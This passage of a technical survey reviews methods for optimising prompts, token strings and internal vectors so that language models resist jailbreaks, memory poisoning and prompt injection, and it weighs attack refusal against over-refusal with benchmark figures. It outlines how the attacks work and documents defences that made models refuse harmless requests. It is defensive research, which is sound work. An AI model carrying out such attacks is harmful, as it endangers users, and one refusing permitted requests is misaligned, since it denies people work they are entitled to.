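A developer who has a refusal score and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests can give both to an ordinary prompt optimiser. Several groups have instead built searches for defence. Some of these produce instructions in plain English, as APE and OPRO do. Others produce a string of tokens that may mean nothing to a person, or vectors that the model processes in place of words. A search needs more access to the model as its results get further from ordinary text.

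| What the search produces | Access it needs | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or demonstrations for the task model | Text in, text out | Yes |
| Instructions for a separate detector | Text in, text out | Yes |
| A string of tokens | Gradients from an open model; any model can then receive the string | The tokens, but often not what they do |
| Fixed vectors | The task model's internals, during the search and in use | No |
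| A vector computed for each input | The task model's internals, during training and in use | No |

### Instructions written from failures

The In-Context Adversarial Game (ICAG) resembles ProTeGi and GEPA, because a model reads failures and writes new instructions. In *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, Yujun Zhou and colleagues started with 80 jailbreaks that people had written. Each round works like this:

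1. The task model answers the jailbreaks under its current system prompt, and a judge separates the attacks that worked from those that failed.
2. An attacking model rewrites the failed jailbreaks, so that the defence has to deal with new ones.
3. For each jailbreak that worked, an assistant model writes a similar but milder request that the task model would refuse. It compares the two and writes a reflection on how to resist the original.
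4. The program puts the reflection in front of the jailbreak and tries again, up to three times.
5. The assistant model turns the successful reflections into general rules, merges them with earlier rules and removes repetition. These rules become the new system prompt.

The assistant model also reflects on harmless requests that the task model wrongly refused, using a sample of 50 from XSTest. The procedure needs only text access and produces a list of rules that a person can read and edit.

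Yujun Zhou and colleagues ran ten rounds and tested the prompts on ten kinds of attack. The models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still useful:

| Task model | Attack success, no defence | Rules from the original jailbreaks only | After ten rounds | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
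| Mistral 7B | 75.6% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.5% | 55.7% | 50.6% | 37.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came before the attacking model had done anything. The contest between attacker and defender, the method's main idea, improved results by about 5 points on Vicuna and hardly at all on the other two models. The prompts also made every model refuse many more harmless questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than a point, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the extra refusals.

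A score that gives equal weight to refusing attacks and answering harmless requests rises from 63% to 72% for GPT-3.5 and from 44% to 45% for Mistral, but falls from 49% to 48% for Vicuna. The new prompt mostly made Mistral and Vicuna refuse more requests of both kinds.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts generally change how readily a model refuses (response bias) more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). One group of prompts in the study puts refusal first, in vague, explicit and "explicit with fallback" versions. The fallback versions include instructions to translate or summarise harmful material when doing so is safe, and to ask a question when the user's intent is unclear. A proposer model could start from wording like this instead of a bare instruction to be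 safe, but the search would still need to test it on borderline requests to find out whether it helps.

ICAG's prompts usually worked on other models too. Moving a prompt to a different model raised the average attack success rate by only 2.9 percentage points. However, 12% of attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded with the rules developed on Vicuna, compared with less than 1% with the rules developed on GPT-3.5 itself.

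### GEPA and similar searches in 2026

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses GEPA directly for defence. The attack plants text that makes an assistant save a false memory, which can affect later conversations. GEPA searched for a suffix to add to the end of the system prompt that would stop this while still letting the assistant save memories when a user asked it to.

A program computed the score without a judge. It ran the model on a small batch of attacks and harmless requests and checked whether the model called the memory tool. The model was supposed to leave the tool alone during an attack and use it for a harmless request, so neither blocking every save nor allowing every save could get the top score.

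With the final suffix, GPT-5.4 saved a false memory in 1% of 100 held-out attacks and saved what the user wanted in all 60 harmless cases. The search had used a weaker model and different attacks, so the suffix transferred well. But all 60 harmless cases were direct requests to remember something, which are the easiest to recognise, and the true failure rate could still be about 5%. The result also concerns a single tool call, which is much easier to score than a long reply to a jailbreak.

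Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, let a model edit an agent's system prompt as well as its bank of safety rules, its memory of difficult failures and its policy on which tools it may use. As in GEPA, the model reads a record of each failed run. It diagnoses the failure, identifies the part responsible and proposes a limited edit. A validity check rejects edits that exploit the evaluator or remove abilities unnecessarily. The program then tests the edited agent for safety and usefulness, and passes the reasons for any rejection to the next round.

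On Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, the average ASR was 34.6% with no defence, 8.6% with the starting version of the four parts, and 5.5% after the search. The starting version accounts for about nine tenths of the total fall. The search also raised utility under attack from 33.5% to 47.6%, a larger benefit than its 3.1-point reduction in ASR.

Qu and colleagues then restored the original version of one part at a time. With the original system prompt, the ASR was 7.0% and utility under attack was 44.9%, so optimising the system prompt made a modest difference to both. Restoring the original memory raised the ASR the most, to 7.7%. These results come from the benchmark that the search used. On AgentHarm, which it did not use, the harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8% and refusals of harmful tasks rose from 78.4% to 86.4%.

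*SafeEvolve* (2026) addresses several problems with refusal searches through its instructions to the proposer model. The proposer receives the current safety prompt, groups of failures, and examples of runs in which the agent recovered. Its new prompt must preserve allowed tasks, avoid broad refusal, and leave out details specific to the benchmark. The proposer must also output the expected gain in safety, the risk to usefulness, and how to undo the change. This makes each edit easier for a person to review, but the risk still has to be measured because the proposer only predicts it.

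Prompts can also be optimised to make a model write safer code. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that GEPA reduced security weaknesses in generated code significantly more than MIPRO did. The right response was secure code that passed its tests, not a refusal, so the result is only indirect evidence about which optimiser would find a better refusal prompt.

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) continues the search after deployment. It uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt optimiser and keeps updating it during repeated attacks. This could help against an attacker who learns from each refusal, but the developer can no longer review one final prompt before release.

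### Choosing from prepared parts

A search can choose from a pool of candidates instead of writing new prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a search for the best demonstration of a refusal among 220 candidates, 20 for each of 11 categories of harm. The program placed each candidate before the user's message and kept the one that gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on 99 attacks. Repeating this for 23 models took 220 × 23 × 99 = 500,940 calls.

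This method resembles BootstrapFewShot with random search, except that the refusals came from a prepared pool and the program tested each one separately. It selected 17 different demonstrations across the 23 models. The best demonstration may depend on the model, but with 220 candidates and only 99 attacks, chance probably contributed too. The selection rule gave no credit for answering harmless requests, so it could not penalise a demonstration that made a model too cautious. The method needs only text access and its result is easy to read, but it makes every request longer, with the refusals alone averaging 787 characters.

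*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search over four optional system-prompt settings and three filter modes. There are only 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations, so the study tested them all. It also ran Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Because the search only combines prewritten options, a developer can check each one in advance, and the search cannot produce an unexpected instruction.

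However, the experiment used the same classifier as both filter and judge. If the classifier misses a harmful reply, the filter lets it through and the judge counts it as safe. The search may therefore favour the filter partly because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes.

### Prompts for a separate detector

A developer can instead leave the task model's prompt alone and optimise the prompt of a detector, a separate model call that labels each message as an attack or not. The developer can then score each candidate prompt by its accuracy on labelled messages, as in ProTeGi's jailbreak task. The detector needs only text access and its prompt is readable, but it adds a model call to every request. If the system blocks every flagged message, each false alarm is an over-refusal.

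Lemos and colleagues tried this with DSPy and GPT-4o mini. They drew balanced sets of 50 training examples and 60 development examples from a collection of 6,142 prompts, 666 of them jailbreaks, and tested the detectors on 50 prompts. They had planned to optimise instructions or demonstrations, but the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked most of the requests, so they used BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch to optimise only the demonstrations.

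Their metric was recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are attacks.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Prompts blocked by Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 72.4% | 100% | 84.0% | 4 |
| DSPy, not optimised | 77.7% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 8 |
| DSPy, optimised | 86.4% | 100% | 92.7% | 6 |
| DSPy, majority vote, not optimised | 89.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 2 |

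The percentages are based on very few messages. The optimised detector caught all 19 attacks that reached it and wrongly flagged three harmless messages. The unoptimised version missed three attacks and wrongly flagged four harmless messages. A majority vote over several answers did almost as well without optimisation, although it requires several calls per message. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that Azure's filter contributed to the high recall by blocking some of the real jailbreaks.

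The reported accuracy of 59% for the handwritten prompt is inconsistent with the other figures. If a detector catches every attack, its only errors are false alarms, so its accuracy cannot be lower than its precision. The optimised detector's 93% accuracy is therefore not evidence of a 34-point gain.

Used alone, recall has the same weakness as refusal rate, since a detector that flags every message scores 100%. Precision also improved in this experiment, but higher recall does not guarantee that.

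In *Optimization of Large Language Model Prompts Using the DSPy Framework*, Milojković (2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano as a detector on a larger public collection of 1,306 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. With a deliberately bad starting prompt, macro-F1 was 0.248. Rewriting the task as a DSPy program, without any optimisation, raised it to 0.689. MIPROv2 raised it to 0.878, or 0.936 when the prompt also contained accurate background information about jailbreaks.

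A good handwritten prompt scored 0.955, so MIPROv2 closed most of the gap between the bad prompt and the good one but did not beat the good one. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 157 prompts, of which the best optimised detector classified 147 correctly and the handwritten one 150. A difference of three prompts is too small to show which detector is better, but the result gives no reason to expect an optimiser to improve a prompt that is already good.

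Milojković also calculated a risk score in which a missed attack counts five times as much as a false alarm:

risk = 5 × missed attacks + false alarms

With accurate background information in each case, the parts of MIPROv2 gave these results:

| What MIPROv2 optimised | Macro-F1, validation | Macro-F1, test | Risk, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.847 | 0.904 | 64 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.860 | 0.885 | 70 |
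| Both | 0.834 | 0.936 | 86 |

The version with the best test score had the highest risk. It made 11 false alarms on the validation set but missed 15 attacks. Another run, which used deliberately misleading background information, missed only six and had a risk of 53. A developer who cares more about missed attacks should therefore weight them more heavily in the metric. The order of the three versions by macro-F1 was also reversed between the validation and test sets, so one run with this amount of data is not enough to choose between them.

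The test split was random and many jailbreaks in the collection use well-known templates, so the scores mostly measure recognition of familiar attacks.

### RPO and strings of tokens

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, by Andy Zhou, Bo Li and Haohan Wang, introduces RPO, a method that searches for a string of 20 tokens to add after the user's message. The string does not have to make sense. RPO optimises the worst-case objective by training the string against the most effective jailbreak available.

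RPO doesn't need a judge to label replies during the search. It measures the probability that the model will produce a particular refusal, y′. If x̃ is the attacked request and s the defensive string, the safe loss is

L_safe = −log p(y′ | x̃, s)

Raising the refusal's probability from 2% to 60% cuts the loss from about 3.9 to about 0.5. As with APE's log-probability score, the loss can improve before the reply changes. But it measures only the probability of the chosen refusal text, so a low loss does not guarantee that everything the model writes afterwards will be safe.

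The search alternates between attack and defence:

1. With the current string in place, apply each available jailbreak to each harmful request. Keep the jailbreak that makes a harmful reply most probable. To save computation, repeat this only every 50 steps.
2. For each position in the string, use gradients to find 256 promising replacement tokens. Calculate the exact safe loss for a random 64 of the possible replacements, and adopt the one with the lowest loss.

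The search uses gradients, so it needs an open model. Zhou, Li and Wang ran it on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack: machine-optimised strings, requests that another model rewrites repeatedly, and a handwritten template. The search took a few hours on a single graphics processor. A developer can add the resulting defensive string to the input of any model, including one available only through a commercial interface.

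The paper's best-known results are an ASR of 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama-2 on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The 6% is for the rewriting attack, which had succeeded 50% of the time without a defence. Llama-2 had little room to improve, since none of the three attacks had succeeded more than 4% of the time. Results on HarmBench, which has a wider range of requests, were much less impressive:

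| Model | Rewriting attack, JailbreakBench | Rewriting attack, HarmBench | Average of six attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 19.2% → 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |

Against the same kind of attack, the string cut GPT-4's ASR by 44 points on one benchmark but by less than 3 on HarmBench. HarmBench includes requests that break copyright or refer to details supplied by the user, and the training set had nothing like them. Its method of judging replies may also account for some of the difference. Either way, the 6% figure is a poor guide to how well the string protects GPT-4 in general.

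On harmless inputs, RPO lowered GPT-4's conversation score on MT-Bench from 9.32 to 9.20 out of 10, and Vicuna's from 6.57 to 5.96. Zhou, Li and Wang found no unnecessary refusals, although models sometimes mentioned the strange string RPO adds when answering a short question. They suggest adding it only to longer messages, but then it would not protect against short attacks.

### What RPO's theory guarantees

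*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* also presents theoretical results that appear to guarantee better robustness, even on new requests and attacks, but these results rely on assumptions much stronger than the experiments can support.

The first result is that RPO cannot make a model less safe on the training requests against the training attack. This assumes that RPO finds the best possible defence. Leaving the input unchanged is one possible defence, so the best one cannot be worse than that. But the actual search tests only a small sample of replacements and may stop at a poor string. Its pseudocode adopts the best replacement in the sample without checking that it improves on the current token. The theory also allows a different best defence for each request, whereas RPO must use one string for all of them.

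A second result covers new requests of the same kind. For n training requests, the probability that the improvement on them exceeds the true improvement by at least ε is at most

exp(−2nε²)

With the experiment's 25 requests and ε = 0.2, the formula gives exp(−2) ≈ 14%. So even if the theory's assumptions hold, there could be a 14% chance of overstating the improvement by 20 points or more. The formula also doesn't account for the luck involved in picking the best of thousands of strings on only 25 requests.

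A more basic problem with the claim about unknown attacks is that the paper's formula compares the undefended model under the new attack with the defended model under the old one. To measure the defence's benefit against a new attack, both models should be tested under that attack.

Suppose the defended model resists 94% of the old attacks. Against a stronger new attack, the undefended model resists 20% of the time and the defended model 25%. The real benefit is 5 percentage points, but the formula gives 94 − 20 = 74. Its result also rises as the new attack gets stronger, although the accompanying text correctly states that RPO may then work less well. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the string helps against unseen attacks.

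### Adding harmless requests to the token search

Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) also uses gradients to choose defence tokens, which it puts before the user's message. According to *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, each step first updates an attack string to make harmful replies more likely, then updates the defence tokens. PAT trains against only this kind of attack, whereas RPO chooses among three.

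PAT's main advantage is that its training data also contain harmless requests with good answers, which discourage over-refusal. RPO's loss covers only harmful requests.

Mo and colleagues report that PAT cut the success rate of advanced attacks to nearly zero while preserving usefulness and adding negligible overhead when the model runs. Like RPO, PAT needs gradients during the search but adds only a short string afterwards. A person can see the string but can't tell why it works.

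### Continuous vectors

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which turns a simple safety prompt into a soft prompt, made of vectors instead of words, and tunes it with gradients. DRO was motivated by the very uneven effects of handwritten safety prompts. With a short one, an early Mistral model still complied with 55% of harmful requests, while some heavily trained Llama models began to refuse harmless ones.

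A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. DRO first estimates a refusal direction, the change in those numbers that makes refusal more likely. It then adjusts the prompt vectors so that the representations of harmful requests move in this direction and those of harmless requests move the opposite way. DRO therefore tries to make the model better at distinguishing the two, not just more likely to refuse. Like other soft prompts, the result is unreadable and works only with access to the model's internals.

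DRO uses the same vectors for every message. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, argue that a fixed addition cannot suit every input. Their method, DDPO, computes a new vector for each message:

1. Before training, find the layer of the model where harmful and harmless requests have the least similar representations. In their five models, this was between 62% and 81% of the way through.
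2. When a message arrives, take the representation of its last token at that layer.
3. Pass it to a small neural network, which produces one defensive vector.
4. Insert the vector at the same layer, and let the rest of the model continue as usual. Reuse the vector for the whole reply.

Training changes only the small network, which learns to produce vectors that lead the model to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests and a helpful reply to harmless ones. Running the network takes little computation, but this method is closer to adding a trained component to the model than to writing a prompt.

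Obidov and colleagues compared DDPO with PAT, RPO and DRO on five open models. The attack examples for training covered two kinds of jailbreak, and the tests covered nine, with 230 attacks of each kind. They also used 500 harmless requests that looked suspicious, such as a request for help from someone who had "bombed" a test. Each cell below gives the average ASR, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered properly:

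| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% / 94.5% | 5.7% / 75.8% | 2.6% / 70.6% | 1.6% / 92.4% | 0.8% / 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% / 91.5% | 62.1% / 86.8% | 58.0% / 97.6% | 40.1% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% / 90.9% | 21.3% / 79.0% | 3.0% / 11.8% | 16.2% / 85.4% | 0.7% / 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% / 69.4% | 8.7% / 68.4% | 3.5% / 70.0% | 6.1% / 76.2% | 1.4% / 93.2% |
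| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% / 96.5% | 69.3% / 96.2% | 71.4% / 89.2% | 62.9% / 98.0% | 1.0% / 95.6% |

The fixed defences gave little protection to OpenChat, and only DRO helped DeepSeek much. RPO protected Vicuna but stopped it from answering 88% of the harmless requests. All five models answered a smaller share of harmless requests with PAT, even though PAT was trained on harmless examples.

RPO and PAT did much worse in these results than in the original reports. The RPO paper reported that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 50% to 49% on Vicuna, whereas Obidov and colleagues measured a fall from 54.7% to 26.0%, close to guessing on a four-choice test. Differences in how the two groups produced or placed the string may explain part of the gap. Developers of a new method also commonly put more effort into tuning it than into tuning its rivals.

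Small differences from the undefended models are also unreliable because the undefended scores on harmless requests seem to come from a different sample. They fit a test of about 1,100 requests, not the 500 that Obidov and colleagues describe. This could matter for RPO's apparent 0.2-point increase in OpenChat's ASR, but not for DDPO's 70-point reduction.

To test whether the improvement came from adapting the vector to each message, Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. The ASR with this vector was 47% for Vicuna and 79% for OpenChat, compared with about 1% for both with DDPO. This is good evidence that adapting the vector to each message was important. But the fixed vector did worse than no defence on three of the five models, so training had produced a poor vector, and a better one might narrow the gap.

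A developer can fix a written prompt by editing it, but fixing DDPO requires adding examples and training the small network again. For example, if an instruction makes a model refuse questions about "bombing" a test, the developer can find the sentence responsible and change it. Developers who rent a model through a text-only interface cannot use DDPO at all.

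## Optimising accuracy and refusal together

A defensive prompt is useful only if the model can still do its job. For example, a shop's customer assistant needs one system prompt that makes it explain refunds correctly and refuse to help with fraud. A search for that prompt scores each candidate on at least two measures, task accuracy and attack refusal. When no candidate is best on both, the developer needs a rule for choosing.

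### Three ways to choose

Suppose a search ends with three prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Attack refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Under prompt C the model refuses everything, including the task questions, so its accuracy is zero.

A weighted sum turns the two scores into one. With weight w on refusal, the combined score is

(1 − w) · accuracy + w · refusal

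This gives scores of 0.80 − 0.20w for A, 0.70 + 0.20w for B, and w for C. A scores highest when w is below 0.25, B when w is between 0.25 and 0.875, and C when w is above 0.875. With equal weights, the scores are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50.

The weight sets an exchange rate between refusal and accuracy. At w = 0.25, three points of refusal are worth one point of accuracy, which is exactly the trade a developer makes by moving from A to B. Few people know in advance what rate they would accept, and the combined score does not show how much accuracy or refusal the search traded away. A prompt with an accuracy of 0.90 and a refusal rate of 0.70 could also have B's score of 0.80.

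A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose a prompt D has an accuracy of 0.75 and a refusal rate of 0.72. It is more accurate than B and has a higher refusal rate than A, but no value of w gives it the highest score, because it beats A only when w is above 0.29 and B only when w is below 0.22.

With a minimum standard, the developer sets a floor for one score and maximises the other. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, define the best feasible prompt as

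p* = argmax over p of μ₁(p), subject to μ₂(p) ≥ τ

where μ₁ is the average score on the main goal, μ₂ the average on the other goal, and τ the floor. If refusal is the main goal and accuracy must be at least 0.75, A is the only one of the original three prompts that qualifies. If D is available, D wins. With the goals reversed, a refusal floor of 0.85 selects B, but a floor of 0.95 selects C, the prompt that makes the model useless.

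An accuracy floor can hide a candidate that narrowly misses it. Lowering the floor from 0.75 to 0.70 changes the winner from A to B and raises refusal by 30 points, but a developer who sees only the winner would not know this. Noise can also change which candidates pass. On a test of 50 questions, B would pass a floor of 0.75 by luck about 22% of the time, and A would fail it about 19% of the time.

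The search needs more tests when the best prompt is close to the floor. Li and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds. It ranks the prompts that seem to meet the floor above those that don't, drops the lowest, and uses its remaining test budget on the rest. In their error bound, the number of tests required grows with the inverse square of the smallest relevant margin. Raising the floor from 0.75 to 0.79 cuts A's margin from 5 points to 1, so the same guarantee takes about 25 times as many tests. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on news summaries, with brevity as one of the scores, but did not test it on safety.

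The remaining option is to keep the whole Pareto front and let the developer choose from it. A, B, C and D are all on the front, because none of them matches or beats another on both scores. The developer can see every available trade-off, but has to recognise that C is worthless even though nothing dominates it. This front is based on scores for each goal, whereas GEPA's is based on scores on individual examples.

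A Pareto front is informative only if the search produces enough different candidates and measures them well. *MAGE* (2026) describes a search over accuracy, prompt length and safety. It reports that three candidates per round were too similar in accuracy for the front to help, but five were enough. *InstOptima* (2023), an early search of this kind, found no clear trade-off between performance and prompt length, and suggests that noise from small test sets may be one reason.

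### Survival of the Safest

Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Safest*, made an early direct attempt to raise accuracy and safety together. They considered Pareto methods too expensive and used a weighted sum to rank the final prompts. Their method, SoS, works like this:

1. Reword a simple starting prompt to get about 50 candidates, and keep about 15 of them.
2. Show a model the mistakes that these prompts led to on one goal, and ask for improved versions. Repeat until the gain is no more than 0.01, then do the same for the other goal.
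3. Merge pairs of surviving prompts.
4. Rank the survivors by weighted sum and return the best five.

Between steps, SoS keeps a prompt if it has the best score on one goal among prompts with nearly the same score on the other. The tolerance is 0.00001, so in practice SoS only compares prompts that tie exactly on one score. A prompt with an accuracy of 0.65 and a refusal rate of 0.50 could be kept alongside A, which scores higher on both, as long as no other prompt tied with it on either score. The selection therefore keeps the whole Pareto front plus some dominated prompts.

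On an animal classification task, the search produced much better candidates when it worked on one goal until progress stopped than when it switched goals after every edit. With accuracy and security weighted equally, the candidates averaged 0.84 with the first method and 0.52 with the second. The switching method averaged 0.99 for accuracy but 0.05 for security. On an easier task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, the choice between the two methods made no difference.

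Sinha and colleagues tested SoS on six tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They describe using 50 test items per task, plus 150 harmful queries from SaladBench, a collection of requests covering six kinds of harm. The security score is the share of those queries for which, according to a judge model, the model did not give harmful help. On three tasks they compared SoS with searches that scored only accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy, then security:

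| Method | Sentiment | Orthography | Animal taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 1.00 |
| PhaseEvo | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.48 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| InstructZero | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.91 |
| SoS, equal weights | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| SoS, all weight on accuracy | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

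The label on the last row corrects an apparent mistake in the paper, which defines α as the weight on security. On the orthography task, the prompt with α = 1 has the highest accuracy and lowest security. With α = 0, the taxonomy prompt has perfect security and slightly lower accuracy. Both results make sense only if α is the weight on accuracy.

APE's prompts had security scores of 0.96, 0.30 and 1.00, so a search that optimises only accuracy can produce a safe prompt on one task and an unsafe one on another. The comparison does not show whether APE made the prompts less safe, because it gives no security scores for the starting prompts. PromptBreeder, which also scored prompts only on accuracy, did about as well as SoS on sentiment and taxonomy. On orthography, it was as accurate as the SoS prompt chosen for accuracy alone, and more secure. Including security in the search therefore clearly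 helped on only one of the three tasks.

That task, orthography, has the sharpest trade-off. Moving from equal weights to all the weight on accuracy raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.71 but cut security from 0.933 to 0.44. Between these two prompts, any weight on security above about 0.17 favours the safer one. SoS also found a prompt with 0.69 accuracy and 0.80 security, so gaining the last 2 points of accuracy meant losing 36 points of security. Under equal weights, the 0.61 prompt scored only slightly higher than one with 0.64 accuracy and 0.90 security, which many developers would prefer.

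The loss of security is far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain. With 50 test items, a 10-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points if the two scores are independent. The number of items is also in doubt, because a score of 0.61 is impossible on 50 questions marked right or wrong.

A model can get a high security score on these tasks without refusing. The instructions for the security edits define a mistake as helping with a malicious task, so a sentiment classifier that answers "negative" to a request for malware has made no mistake. One SoS prompt tells the model to give the sentiment "without any additional information or suggestions". This is a good defence for a classifier, which only needs to give a label, but it would make a general assistant useless. The harmful queries were also a fixed set that nobody adapted to the new prompts, so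 a score of 0.93 does not measure resistance to a determined attacker.

### Keeping several kinds of winner

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, postpone the choice between goals until the search has finished. Their method rewrites an agent's instructions for each user request instead of finding one prompt for all of them. The instructions are a short set of rules on planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. Each request takes seven complete runs:

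1. Run the agent with its default instructions, and score its task performance, the quality of its steps and its safety risk. The risk score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far untrusted text influenced the agent.
2. For each of the three goals, take the best run so far on that goal and ask a model to fix its remaining weakness. For the other two goals, consider only runs with a task score within 0.02 of the best.
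3. Run the agent with each of the three new sets of instructions, and add the results to an archive, which keeps only runs that no other run dominates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Discard any run with a lower task score or higher risk than the first one. From the rest, choose the run with the best steps, using safety and then task score to break ties.

The method therefore searches using a Pareto front, then chooses a result that meets a minimum standard. The first run always meets this standard, so the method always has a result to return.

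On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under constraints such as a budget, Jiang and colleagues compared MOAE with several other ways of using seven runs. Each cell gives the task score, where higher is better, then the safety risk, where lower is better:

| Method | Qwen3-30B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.748 / 0.304 | 0.631 / 0.275 |
| Best of seven independent runs | 0.557 / 0.369 | 0.816 / 0.280 | 0.705 / 0.244 |
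| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.546 / 0.391 | 0.792 / 0.207 | 0.643 / 0.280 |
| GEPA variant | 0.578 / 0.469 | 0.807 / 0.250 | 0.713 / 0.284 |
| MOAE | 0.585 / 0.400 | 0.844 / 0.208 | 0.726 / 0.179 |
| MOAE, highest task score | 0.668 / 0.499 | 0.871 / 0.247 | 0.750 / 0.263 |
| MOAE, lowest risk | 0.497 / 0.129 | 0.650 / 0.063 | 0.538 / 0.022 |

MOAE had a higher task score than the weighted sum and the GEPA variant on all three models. Its risk was much lower than the weighted sum's only on DeepSeek, and on Qwen3 seven independent runs gave a lower risk than MOAE. GEPA normally looks for one reusable prompt, but the variant rewrites the instructions separately for each request and receives feedback only on the task, so these results don't test GEPA itself.

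The weighted sum's result depended on its weights. On Gemma, giving safety half the weight cut the risk from 0.207 to 0.142 but also lowered the task score from 0.792 to 0.742. Jiang and colleagues tried only four sets of weights and do not claim that MOAE would beat every other set.

On DeepSeek, the weighted sum and the GEPA variant have a slightly higher average risk than a single run. This does not fit the description of the experiment, in which every search method used the same final rule, rejecting any run riskier than the first. The first runs probably differed between methods, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

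The comparison on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, did not include a weighted sum or GEPA. With Qwen3 and the benchmark's official attacks, 6 of 64 attacks succeeded against a single run, 5 against the best of seven and none against MOAE. The single run completed 29 tasks, the best of seven 33 and MOAE 37. MOAE's result is good for both goals, but with no successes in 64 attempts, the true success rate of attacks could still be almost 5%.

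These figures cover only the run that MOAE returned. If one of the other six runs had forwarded the user's contacts to a stranger, discarding that run would not undo the disclosure. The method is therefore suitable only where the agent can do trial runs without real effects, such as in a copy of the user's mailbox. MOAE also used about 397,000 tokens per travel request with Gemma, compared with 57,000 for a single run.

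### Searching the settings around a prompt

A developer can also search the settings that control how the model generates text. d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026) introduced *SafeTune*, which chooses among three fixed system prompts and adjusts five settings, including temperature and the penalty for repeating words. It aims to reduce the share of harmful replies and to increase relevance, measured by the similarity between the reply and the request. It searches with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that favours candidates on the Pareto front.

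A relevance score penalises a flat refusal, although it does not measure accuracy. In one example, a user who envied friends' savings asked how to build a fake banking site and steal their passwords. The original model declined but then outlined how such sites are built. With SafeTune's settings, it declined and suggested ways for the user to feel more secure. A score based only on refusal would not reward those suggestions.

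d'Aloisio and colleagues found large improvements in both harmfulness and relevance, but the experiment was very narrow. It used one model with 0.8 billion parameters and two harmful requests, with a separate search for each. The searches tuned the settings on the same request that they were later tested on, and no harmless requests were included. The most influential setting was the repetition penalty, and the best configurations encouraged repetition. That could easily be a quirk of a very small model.

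*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* combines its goals in a weighted sum. For each of its 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings for Mistral-7B, the score to minimise is

0.4 · malware ASR + 0.4 · jailbreak ASR + 0.1 · flagged harmless requests + 0.1 · delay

with each term normalised. The third term is the share of harmless requests whose replies a classifier labels as harmful. It is meant to stand in for over-refusal, but an accurate classifier would pass every refusal, so a prompt like C would get a perfect score on the first three terms, and its short replies would reduce the delay. The score contains no measure of task accuracy that could prevent this. The search avoided the problem only because none of its 48 combinations told the model to refuse everything.

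The full grid took 48 × 150 = 7,200 replies. Optuna found similar settings in 24 trials of 30 replies each. Retesting the best five on all 150 requests brought its total to 1,470 replies, about a fifth of the grid's total.

It is unclear whether the combinations differed much in ASR. Malware ASR ranged from 38% to 60% across the grid, but each figure comes from 50 requests and has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could account for most of that range. Jailbreak ASR was between 88% and 100% for every combination.

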